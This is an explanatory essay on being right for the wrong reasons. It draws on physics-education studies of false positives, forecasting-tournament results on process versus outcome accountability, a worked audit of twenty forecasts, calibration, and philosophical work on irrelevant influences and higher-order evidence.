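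In a related experiment in 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions became more realistic when they wrote down a reason they might be wrong. Writing down a reason they might be right made no such difference, presumably because they had already thought of some.

It is safer still to judge before knowing which side the judgment will help. Someone reading about a study of capital punishment can decide how good its methods are before looking at the results, so they don't need to imagine the opposite result.

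### Questions that good and bad methods answer differently

A bad rule is easiest to catch on a question where it gives a different answer from a good one. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so you can't tell from that question whether a pupil understands fractions. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) did this with physics in *Making Sense of Students' Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions*. They surveyed 1,046 students at the University of Massachusetts in the first days of an introductory course. About half of the students first answered a well-known question about which of two metal balls lands first when both fall from the top of a two-storey building. The balls are the same size, but one is twice as heavy as the other. They land at about the same time, and 69% of the students said so.

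The other half first answered a question about the force on each ball as it falls. The force on the heavier ball is twice as large, but that ball also has twice the mass to accelerate, so the two fall together. 35% chose the right answer, and 49% said the forces were about equal.

Dufresne and colleagues suspect that many students had learned in class a rule like "everything is the same for falling objects", which gives the right answer about time but the wrong one about force. At the end of the survey, everyone answered a question about both. Of the 362 students who had earlier been right about the time, 169 got both right, and almost as many, 160, wrongly said that the balls land together because the forces on them are equal.

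Asking the students how sure they were would not have distinguished those who got everything right from those who chose equal forces and equal times. On the final question, 74% of the first group and 72% of the second said they were confident.

When you use this test on yourself, it can catch only the bad methods you think to check for. A woman who believes she is a good judge of character might wonder whether she simply trusts people who speak well. She could look at how she has judged honest people who speak badly and swindlers who speak well. If she has never met either, her successes so far could come from good judgment or from trusting good speakers.

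### Asking for the reason as well as the answer

The *two-tier test* is a standard way for science teachers to find right answers given for wrong reasons. Students choose an answer and then the reason for it. If each part has four options, a student who guesses at both has a 25% chance of getting the answer right but about a 6% chance of getting both right.

That makes the test sound stricter than it is, because people choose reasons that fit their answers. In the final question about the falling balls, only two of the options had the balls landing together. A student who remembered that the balls land together but guessed why had a 50% chance of picking the right explanation.

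In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) measured how often this kind of success happens. The question about the falling balls comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used 30-question test of basic mechanics. The researchers analysed 1,110 responses from students at four Japanese universities, who took the test with extra questions that checked the understanding behind four of the answers. They counted an answer as a false positive if the student got the original question right but at least one of the extra questions wrong.

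In one of the four questions, a car pushes a truck at a constant speed, and students compare the forces the car and truck exert on each other. The forces are equal because two objects always push on each other equally hard, but some students think they are equal because the speed is constant. That reasoning would lead them to the wrong answer if the car and truck were speeding up, since the forces would still be equal.

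Among students who scored 15 out of 30 on the whole test, 55% got this question right without passing the extra questions. On two others, about the path of a moving ball, 57% and 62% did. These percentages are of all students with that score, including those who answered wrongly, so false positives made up an even larger share of the correct answers. On the fourth question, where earlier interviews had found no clearly mistaken reasoning that led to the right answer, the figure was 11%. Across the four questions, these students got an average of nearly two points from correct answers given without understanding.

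Medical students did much better in a study by Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), *Guessing right*. They had 148 students diagnose simulated patients and explain each diagnosis. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 92% came with a correct explanation and 7% with a mistaken one, and in 1% the student admitted to guessing. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* reports faulty reasoning behind only 10 of the 2,379 answers that earned credit on another medical test, which compares students' judgments with those of an expert panel.

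Part of the difference comes from how the researchers marked the reasons. Braun and colleagues accepted any explanation that contained no false statement, and counted a diagnosis as a guess only if the student said so. The students also wrote their explanations after choosing a diagnosis, so some may have worked out a good reason for an answer they had reached another way. In the physics study, a careless slip on one extra question could turn a correct answer into a false positive.

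But the tasks also differ. It is hard to name a disease correctly from a patient's history and test results without understanding the case, but a student can pick the right one of five statements about a car and a truck by using a half-remembered rule. Even the medical figures varied, and for one patient with heart failure only 70% of the explanations behind correct diagnoses were right. The rate at which right answers come from wrong reasons therefore varies with how many wrong routes lead to the right answer and how many people take them.

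Xiao, Han and colleagues point out that giving credit only when both the answer and the reason are right removes many false positives but ignores students who partly understand. Crediting each separately recognises those students but rewards guessing. The stricter rule is usually better for someone checking whether to trust her own reasoning, because she wants to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

### Answering for reasoning or for results

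Because good results can come from bad reasoning, it might be best to judge people by their reasoning alone. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both. Everyone had the same training and could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile.

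Half of the reasoning score depended on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half depended on how useful other trained forecasters found a person's written explanations. The researchers told people in this group that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores.

The people held accountable for their accuracy did best. The table gives the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts, on the version of the scale where 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

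| What people answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |

Individual forecasters differed less than these averages. On early questions, those held accountable for their reasoning were about as accurate as those held accountable for results, and fell behind only on later ones. This suggests that people accountable for results learned more from experience. A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members had joined in a different way and had no training, so it is hard to say how much of that gap was due to accountability.

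People held accountable for their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations than people held accountable for accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

Two commenters on the fencing post argued about this question. One said people should fix flaws in their reasoning whether or not their predictions come true. The other replied that the only way to find out what counts as a flaw is to see which habits lead to mistakes. The tournament gives some support to the reply. The guidelines were sensible, and in every group, people who reported following them more often were more accurate. But scoring people on their reasoning still produced worse forecasts than scoring them on results.

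That may not hold where results are scarce. Forecasters in the tournament had more than 130 clear outcomes to learn from, and most people get far fewer. The task matters too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three experiments that answering for one's reasoning led to better judgments than answering for results in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports that a focus on reasoning led to better choices about which projects to fund. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen) found that making people justify how they had reached their judgments changed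 neither their accuracy nor their approach.

Someone who wants to know whether to trust her reasoning should keep track of how good both her reasons and her results are. Results alone can't distinguish skill from luck until there are many of them, and reasons that look good, even to other people, may not lead to good predictions.

### An audit of twenty forecasts

Suppose the woman who predicted the minister's resignation made 20 yes-or-no forecasts last year, wrote down her reasons each time, and was right about 16. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least 16 right only 0.6% of the time, so at first she appears to be a skilled forecaster.

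She then sorts the forecasts by whether she predicted a change. In 12 she said that nothing would change: the government would survive, the border would stay closed, the central bank would leave interest rates alone. In the other eight she predicted a change.

| Forecast | Number | Right | Chance that a coin does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Something changes | 8 | 5 | 36% |
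| All | 20 | 16 | 0.6% |

Most of her correct forecasts were that things would stay as they were. Someone who knew nothing about politics and forecast no change all 20 times would have been right 14 times, on the same 11 forecasts and on the three where she wrongly predicted a change. Her judgment made a difference only on the eight forecasts of change, where she was right five times and the other person would have been right three times.

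Comparing those eight forecasts to coin flips is fair only if the questions were open, meaning that a well-informed person would have been undecided. If changes like these usually happen three times in ten, someone who predicted them blindly would get at least five out of eight only 6% of the time, and her record would look much better than it does against a coin. She can check whether the questions were open by looking up what bookmakers or other forecasters were saying when she made each forecast. Suppose they were undecided.

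Next she compares her written reasons with what happened. They hold up in only two of her five successful forecasts of change. In the other three, including the minister's resignation, the change came about in a way she had not expected.

She should go through the three failed forecasts of change in the same way. A commenter on the fencing post asks who keeps the credit if people lose it for being right for the wrong reasons but gain none for being wrong for the right ones. Perhaps another minister's party did turn against him, as she expected, and he stayed because his only possible successor was caught up in a scandal. She can give herself some credit for that, but unless she is equally strict about reasons when a forecast succeeds, she will be making excuses for her failures.

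Deciding whether a reason holds up takes judgment, and a forecaster will judge her reasons more kindly when she knows the forecast came true. It would be better to give her reasons to someone who doesn't know the results and ask how likely those reasons made each prediction.

The audit shows that her record of 16 out of 20 is mostly evidence that things tend to stay the same, rather than the strong evidence of insight into politics it seemed to be. It does not prove that she lacks skill, because eight forecasts are far too few for that. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get five or fewer out of eight about 20% of the time.

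### What calibration adds

If she also wrote down how confident she was, she can check her *calibration*, the match between her stated confidence and how often her claims prove true. When a well-calibrated person makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. Unlike counting right answers, this check can reveal that she is right fairly often but not nearly as often as she thinks.

In many studies, people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that this gap doesn't justify the common conclusion among psychologists that people are irrationally overconfident. He defines overconfidence as being more confident than one's evidence warrants, whereas calibration studies measure how often people's opinions are true. Even perfectly rational opinions can be true less often than people's confidence in them implies.

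One of his examples is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so you should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. If 100 tosses produce only 30 heads, you are badly calibrated, but you were unlucky, not irrational. In another example, someone draws a coin from an urn containing 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, then tosses it ten times. You should again be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will. Here you can know in advance that your calibration will be terrible and that your opinions are exactly right. A student whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook may also be wrong more often than she expects, through no fault in her reasoning.

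Poor calibration is still evidence of overconfidence when two conditions hold. The first, which Dorst calls Deference, is that if you knew how confident the person's evidence entitled them to be in a set of claims, you would be equally confident in each one. This fails if you know something they don't, such as that their textbook is out of date. The second, Independence, is that once you know how much confidence the evidence supported, learning that one claim is false gives you no reason to doubt the others. The coins in the urn violate this condition, as would ten forecasts that all depend on interest rates.

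He illustrates the effect with Calvin, who is 80% confident in each of 50 claims. We don't know how confident he should have been, and think any figure from 60% to 99% is equally likely. There is then a 37.5% chance that he should have been less than 75% confident, which would make him substantially overconfident. If both conditions hold and we learn that 70% of his claims were true, that chance should rise to 78%. But if we also learn that the questions were tricky, so that even rational answers would be true ten percentage points less often than usual, the same result should lower the chance to 22%.

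Researchers nearly always learn how many questions people got right overall, and this score partly reflects luck. When a test turns out to be hard, part of the reason may be that people had weak evidence, which a rational person would allow for, but part is usually bad luck, which nobody could have allowed for. In Dorst's simulations of a perfectly rational person, average confidence was 75% on tests where 75% of the answers were right. It fell only to 72.7% on tests where 60% were right, and rose only to 77% where 90% were right. So the rational person looked overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

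Dorst found the same pattern, but stronger, when he asked roughly 200 Americans which of two cities had more people. On questions that fewer than 75% of people got right, average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 45%. On the easier ones, confidence was 85% and accuracy was 92%. Perfectly rational people would have shown some of this difference, but not all of it. The results better fitted the assumption that people were rational on average but often far off on particular questions. They also fitted well with the assumption that some people had misleading evidence about cities, though Dorst thought of applying that explanation only after seeing the results.

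His argument is a good reason not to treat poor calibration as proof of bad reasoning, but it does not show that people reason well. If they are often far off on particular questions, being right on average is little help to anyone relying on one of their answers. He also accepts that calibration is a good guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, and so to how they could improve. Someone whose 80% claims keep coming true only 60% of the time should lower her confidence on similar questions, whether the errors come from her reasoning or her textbook.

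Good calibration doesn't prove that someone reasons well either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a man who says every morning that there is a 30% chance of rain will be almost perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. Calibration measures only whether his numbers are right on average, so it doesn't show that he can't tell which days will be wet.

### Which beliefs people test

All of these tests take effort, and people may make that effort only for views they dislike. The students who read about capital punishment could find flaws in a study, but they looked harder when they disagreed with its result. A person who was right also has less reason to look for flaws. One commenter on the fencing post wrote that a correct prediction can be "an excuse for overlooking flaws" in how one made it.

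Testing only unwelcome arguments can mislead someone even if she applies the test correctly. Suppose a woman has heard 40 arguments about politics, 20 for conclusions she likes and 20 for conclusions she dislikes, and half of each group are bad. Her test catches eight in ten bad arguments and never rejects a good one. If she tests all of them, she will have 12 left on each side. If she tests only those she dislikes, she will have 20 arguments for her views and 12 against, and the case for her views will seem much stronger to her. She won't find the problem by rechecking the arguments she rejected, because all of them were bad.

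Another LessWrong post, *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, advises people to search for errors in their own views as they would in another person's theory if someone were betting their lives on it. This is good advice, but it relies on people being suspicious of something they already believe. It is easier to remove their choice of what to check, for example by drawing lots or by deciding in January to audit every forecast made that year. If the woman with the 20 forecasts had checked only the four that failed, instead of all of them, she would not have discovered that three of her best predictions had come true for reasons she never thought of.

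## What should you doubt once you find that a right belief was badly formed?

The woman who audited her 20 forecasts now knows that three of them, including one that a minister would resign, came true for reasons she hadn't thought of. She has no reason to doubt that he resigned, since all the newspapers reported it, but she should trust her way of predicting resignations less. It is harder to say how much the discovery should affect her other beliefs, such as her opinions about the economy or her colleagues.

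### Beliefs with new support

By the evening of her picnic, the optimist had spent a whole day outdoors without getting wet, so her belief that the day was dry was no longer based on a wish. If she then realised that it had begun as one, she would have reason to distrust her hopes, but not to wonder whether it had rained.

Rejecting a conclusion because your first argument for it was bad is also a mistake, since a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a medicine works, and a study raises his confidence to 80%. He then notices that the study tested a different medicine. He should go back to 50%, not down to 20%. If he later reads a sound study whose results are nine times as likely if the medicine works, he should be 90% confident, just as if he had never seen the first study. But he should check that he didn't accept the second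 study because it agreed with what he already believed.

As a juror, Miss Not convicted Mansour because he looked suspicious. If a confession proves he is guilty, she should keep her verdict but stop judging people by their faces. Without a confession, she can still review the evidence she ignored and, if it convinces her, base her belief in his guilt on that. But people find arguments more convincing when they already accept the conclusion, so she should also ask a juror who didn't share her hunch how strong the case was.

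In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) describes two common ways to recover a belief after starting to doubt it. Someone who has left home and wonders whether the stove is off may remember wiping it and reason that they would have noticed if it had been on. Someone who believes their grandmother grew up in Massachusetts, but can't remember learning this, may reason that a relative probably told them and that relatives usually know such things. In the second case, having the belief is itself evidence that it is true.

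If Miss Not has forgotten everything about the trial except her verdict, she can't recover it in either way. She has no evidence left to reason from, and her belief that Mansour is guilty shows only that he looked suspicious to her.

### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about bootstrapping) chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. It separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on the world, such as "most bachelors rent". Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford,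 and this disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example of a relevant cause. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. This memory explains his belief and is a good reason for it. Cohen could not offer his choice of university as a reason for his own belief, though it may explain why he holds it.

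Such influences shape everyone's beliefs, so if they were always a reason for doubt, people would have to doubt nearly everything. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that an influence is a reason for doubt only if it put you at risk of violating your own standards of reasoning. He imagines a scholar who chose between the two universities by tossing a coin, and describes two ways Oxford might have affected him.

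In one version, both universities teach the same standards, but students at each are too easily impressed by the local experts and accept arguments that are flawed by their own standards. If the scholar learns this, he should become less confident. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning even when people feel clear-headed. She should doubt her calculation even if she did it perfectly.

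In the other version, the two universities teach different standards, and students perfectly apply the ones they are taught. Elga says that the scholar then has no special reason for doubt. He may feel uneasy, because at least one university must be teaching bad standards and he has no independent reason to think it was the other one. But nobody has independent reasons for their most basic standards, with or without a coin toss. Elga concludes that the coin toss only draws attention to an existing, general sceptical worry.

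This has an odd consequence. Suppose someone tells you that they tossed a coin last night and, if it landed tails, put your brain in a vat and fed it the experiences you would have had anyway. You could hardly reply that you were lucky it landed heads. Elga answers that people can correct for how things look, as they do when they put on tinted glasses, but can't step back in the same way from their judgment as a whole. So he thinks it is sometimes reasonable to say that you were lucky to end up with good standards.

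Skipper (2022), in *Can Arbitrary Beliefs be Rational?*, argues that three attractive claims can't all be true:

1. A belief can be rational even if it reflects influences that the believer admits have nothing to do with its truth.
2. Rational people expect their own beliefs to be more accurate than any particular alternative.
3. Rational people don't credit themselves with certain kinds of luck in reaching the truth.

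Suppose a woman thinks the police are corrupt but admits that she would not think so if she had grown up in another neighbourhood. She also admits that she has no independent reason to think her own neighbourhood is a better guide. If she still expects her belief to be more accurate than the one she would have had, she has to think she was lucky to grow up where she did. Elga in effect gives up the third claim. Skipper doesn't say which claim to give up.

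Elga's test gives the right result for Miss Not, who has violated her own standards, since she would probably agree that a face is not evidence. It works less well for a pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits. He may be following his own standards, because he thinks that is how fractions work. Elga could reply that the trick conflicts with other standards the pupil accepts, such as that 12/24 can't equal both 1/2 and 1/4. But the pupil discovers that conflict only when he tries the trick on a fraction where it fails. If he learns before then that his teacher chose what to teach him by tossing a coin, he surely already has some reason to worry.

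### Losing the explanation

Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that people's own standards may require them to doubt their reasoning even when they have followed those standards perfectly. One widely shared standard is to prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents. Reliable reasoning about a subject is a striking fact, so if someone finds out that her reliability could only be an accident, she has some reason to doubt that her reasoning is reliable at all.

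Schechter asks us to imagine that there are many consistent sets of standards for some subject and only one is correct. In one story, God gives you the correct set because he wants you to know the truth. In another, he picks your set by tossing coins. The second story is much more unsettling, although in both cases you have no independent reason to think that your standards are correct. Elga's diagnosis can't explain this difference. Schechter attributes it to the fact that only the first story explains why you would be right.

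Schechter allows one possible exception. Some philosophers argue that nobody can rationally doubt their most fundamental rules of reasoning, because they would need those rules to doubt anything. If that is right, a person who learns that such a rule came from a coin toss might be puzzled but still entitled to use it. The exception probably does not cover a feel for the weather or a knack for reading faces, since few people would consider these fundamental rules.

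His point applies to people who were right by luck. The optimist could explain her success by her feel for the weather until she noticed that she believed what she hoped was true. Now she can't explain why she was right, so she has less reason to expect to be right again.

### Possible error and probable error

Vavova looks for a rule that separates harmful influences from harmless ones. In her main example, you watch a video as part of an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, all of whom interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They can't say which group you were in.

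It would be a terrible reason to dismiss the warning if you argued that pet therapy works and you believe it works, so you were lucky not to be in the group with the cues. The experimenter, who also read the data, can make the same argument about herself. The difference is that you have evidence of a 50% chance that you saw hidden cues, while she has no evidence that she saw any, though like anyone she might have without knowing it. If people who saw no cues are right about such data 90% of the time, and people who saw them are right 50% of the time, you should be about 70% confident in your conclusion.

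Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good *independent* reason to think you are mistaken about it. An independent reason doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led you to it. By this rule, Cohen should probably worry, because he thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. If their graduates disagree about a question with a right answer, at least one university is leading students to a wrong one, and he can't say that Harvard is the one doing so without relying on his own opinion of the distinction. But if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard students were more likely to be following their teacher.

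According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. In Cohen's case, clever people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. White argues that disagreement would still be the real worry even if Harvard had no graduate students, as long as it would have produced sceptics if it had. Vavova replies that people should also worry if they learn that a dictator has brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, even though nobody disagrees. She seems to be right. Disagreement is one way to find out that you may have reasoned badly, and auditing your own forecasts is another.

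### When a belief is independent of the truth

Schoenfield describes what it is to regard a belief as arbitrary using probabilities. For a claim p, you think that

P(I come to believe p | p is true) = P(I come to believe p | p is false)

and likewise for coming to believe that p is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the fact that you believe p is no evidence for it.

In Schoenfield's simplest case, one coin toss decides whether a wall is red or blue, and a second decides which colour it will look to you. Most people would rather stay 50% confident that the wall is red than believe what they see. The Brier score, on which lower is better, gives one explanation. Staying at 50% scores 0.25, while moving to 80% or 20% on the strength of how the wall looks scores 0.04 half the time and 0.64 the other half, an average of 0.34. (If the score were the simple difference between the forecast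 and the outcome, rather than its square, both policies would average 0.5.)

This argument works only if you would otherwise be at 50%. On many questions, people who set aside their belief are left with no particular level of confidence. Schoenfield's example is someone who believes that people are not reincarnated, but only because of where they grew up. If they set aside this belief and everything else they learned from the same community, they end up with no opinion about reincarnation, rather than being 50% confident that it happens. Schoenfield argues that it is hard to find a reason, based on accuracy alone, to prefer having no opinion. If that is right, the person may return to their old belief, though perhaps with less confidence.

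Schoenfield acknowledges that this permission applies equally to the opposite belief. It may comfort someone who can't help having an opinion about reincarnation, but it doesn't restore trust in how they reached that opinion. Even if it turned out to be true, they would have been right for no good reason.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well you have reasoned, rather than about the question itself. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, but it should make him less confident in his diagnosis until he has checked it.

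Christensen thinks that such evidence should lower your confidence even if you reasoned perfectly. In another of his cases, researchers ask you what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. You correctly answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell you that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always get such questions wrong without noticing anything unusual. If you can't tell whether you are immune, your confidence should fall to about 20%, even though your answer follows from the premises. A friend who reasoned the same way but drank no coffee can stay certain of the answer.

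This differs from ordinary evidence that a source is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) contrasts it with learning that a wall that looks red is under a red light. You then have less reason to think the wall is red, but you can still see that you responded sensibly to how it looked. After the coffee, you have to doubt whether you responded sensibly.

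Defenders of the "right reasons" view think a person who reasoned correctly can keep her conclusion. Thomas Kelly defended a version of this view in 2005 for cases where people disagree after seeing the same evidence. If one of them judged the evidence correctly, it still supports her opinion despite the other person's mistake. Kelly later took the more moderate position that people should consider both the original evidence and the opinions others have formed about it.

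Michael Titelbaum argued for the right-reasons view in 2015. He starts from the idea that nobody can rationally hold a belief while thinking it irrational to hold it. Suppose the evidence requires a conclusion, but you could rationally come to think the evidence forbids it. You could not then rationally accept the conclusion, although the evidence requires it. Titelbaum infers that it is never rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires, so someone who has weighed the evidence correctly can stand by her judgment when an equal disagrees.

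Other philosophers reject Titelbaum's starting point. They think the pilot at high altitude should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because her instruments support that conclusion, while also believing that she probably misjudged what they support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count each conclusion as correct and decide that altitude never affects her judgment. The driver Roxanne reasoned similarly when she concluded that her fuel gauge was reliable just by reading it.

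The right-reasons view is hard to use as advice, because a pilot who has made a mistake can feel as sure as one who has calculated correctly. Suppose that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right half the time, but all stay 99% confident. Their average Brier score would be 0.49, compared with 0.25 if they all dropped to 50% (lower is better). Pilots who never make mistakes would do better to ignore the warning, but the warning gives each pilot a reason to doubt that they are one of them.

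The dispute hardly matters for someone who has already found that she reasoned badly. The right-reasons view lets only people who reasoned correctly keep their confidence, so it doesn't help Miss Not. The dispute matters more for Miss Knowit, the juror who convicted Mansour because of the evidence. Suppose she learns that most jurors in her position are swayed by a defendant's face. Christensen would have her lower her confidence, while a defender of the right-reasons view would let her keep it. She can avoid much of the problem by asking someone who has never seen Mansour to read the evidence.

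### How far doubt should spread

A badly based belief usually shares its origin with other beliefs, which then come into doubt too. When Schoenfield's believer doubts what their community taught them about reincarnation, they also doubt what it taught them about souls and religious texts. But they have no new reason to doubt what they learned elsewhere, such as how to read a map.

Suppose a share w of a woman's beliefs comes from a bad route that is right half the time, and the rest come from routes that are right 85% of the time. Her overall reliability is then:

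0.5w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.35w

The table gives this figure for three values of w, along with the chance that five of her beliefs are all true if they are independent.

| Share of beliefs from the bad route | One belief is true | Five beliefs are all true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 44% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 36% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 23% |

Even if three in ten of her beliefs come from a method no more reliable than a coin toss, nearly three quarters of all her beliefs are true. Discovering this should not make her doubt everything, but it should make her noticeably more careful about long arguments, which can fail if any one premise is false.

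She should use the overall figure only for beliefs whose origin she can't identify. If she can tell exactly which ones came from the bad route, she should be 50% confident in those and leave the others at 85%. Usually she can sort them only roughly, but that still lets her limit most of her doubt to the suspicious ones. Suppose 20 of her 200 beliefs came from the bad route, and she marks 40 as suspicious, including 16 of those 20. On average, 71% of the suspicious beliefs will be true, compared with 84% of the other 160.

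To estimate w, she could pick 20 beliefs at random and check how she formed each one. If two came from the bad route, her best estimate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Her overall reliability could then be anywhere from about 74% to 85%. If she checked only beliefs she already suspected, she would probably overestimate w. She may also miss some badly based beliefs, because people often give themselves good reasons for them.

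### Does the doubt undermine itself?

A person who finds a fault in her reasoning finds it by reasoning. If the fault gives her grounds to distrust her reasoning, it seems she should also distrust the discovery, and then she may have no grounds left to doubt her reasoning.

But doubting a test doesn't clear a belief that the test has flagged. Suppose again that 10% of the woman's beliefs come from the bad route, and that she has a test that flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. If it flags a belief, there is a 64% chance that the belief came from the bad route, so she should be about 63% confident that it is true. But she is running the test with the same fallible mind, so perhaps it really flags only 60% of the bad cases and 15% of the others. In that case, the chance that the belief came from the bad route falls to 31%, and she should be 74% confident in it. If the test is worthless and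 flags both kinds equally often, her confidence should return to 81.5%, where it was before she ran the test. That is still below the 85% she could have if she knew that the belief came from a good route.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the principle that evidence of bad reasoning should lower one's confidence. Many able philosophers reject this principle, which is some evidence that anyone who accepts it has reasoned badly. But if she gives it up for that reason, she loses her reason for giving it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga exempts such principles from doubt, while Christensen holds that people should keep following the principle even when they rationally doubt it. Both replies have drawbacks, but a juror can work out whether a face influenced her verdict without resolving this problem.

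Scepticism is a more general threat, and it follows if people must have independent grounds for trusting every source they use. Vavova's rule avoids it by requiring doubt only when people have independent reason to think they are unreliable. She imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have no beliefs left to help him judge whether Oxford had misled him, so her rule would not require him to change his mind. This result is uncomfortable because the rule requires the least doubt from someone whose beliefs all depend on a single doubtful one. But few people are in that position, and a juror who doubts her judgment of faces is not one of them.

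People are usually quicker to find faults of this kind in others than in themselves. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them, and asks how often debunking can justify keeping a belief that others dispute. Suppose unbiased people are right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and biased people 50% of the time, and a woman disagrees with a man she knows is biased. If she knows she is unbiased, she can be 80% confident that she is right. If she is as likely to be biased as not, she should be 65% confident, and if she is certainly biased too, 50%. Debunking him therefore supports her belief only to the extent that she has reason to think she is less biased than he is. Because of the bias blind spot, she can't find that reason just by examining her own thoughts.

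In his 2022 book *Bias*, Kelly argues that biased people can still have knowledge. Suppose a mother would believe her son innocent of a burglary whatever the evidence, but he was sitting across the table from her when it happened. If she believes he is innocent because she saw him there, it is natural to say she knows it. Learning how biased she is should not make her doubt what she saw that evening, but it should make her doubt her belief in his innocence the next time someone accuses him of something she wasn't there to see.
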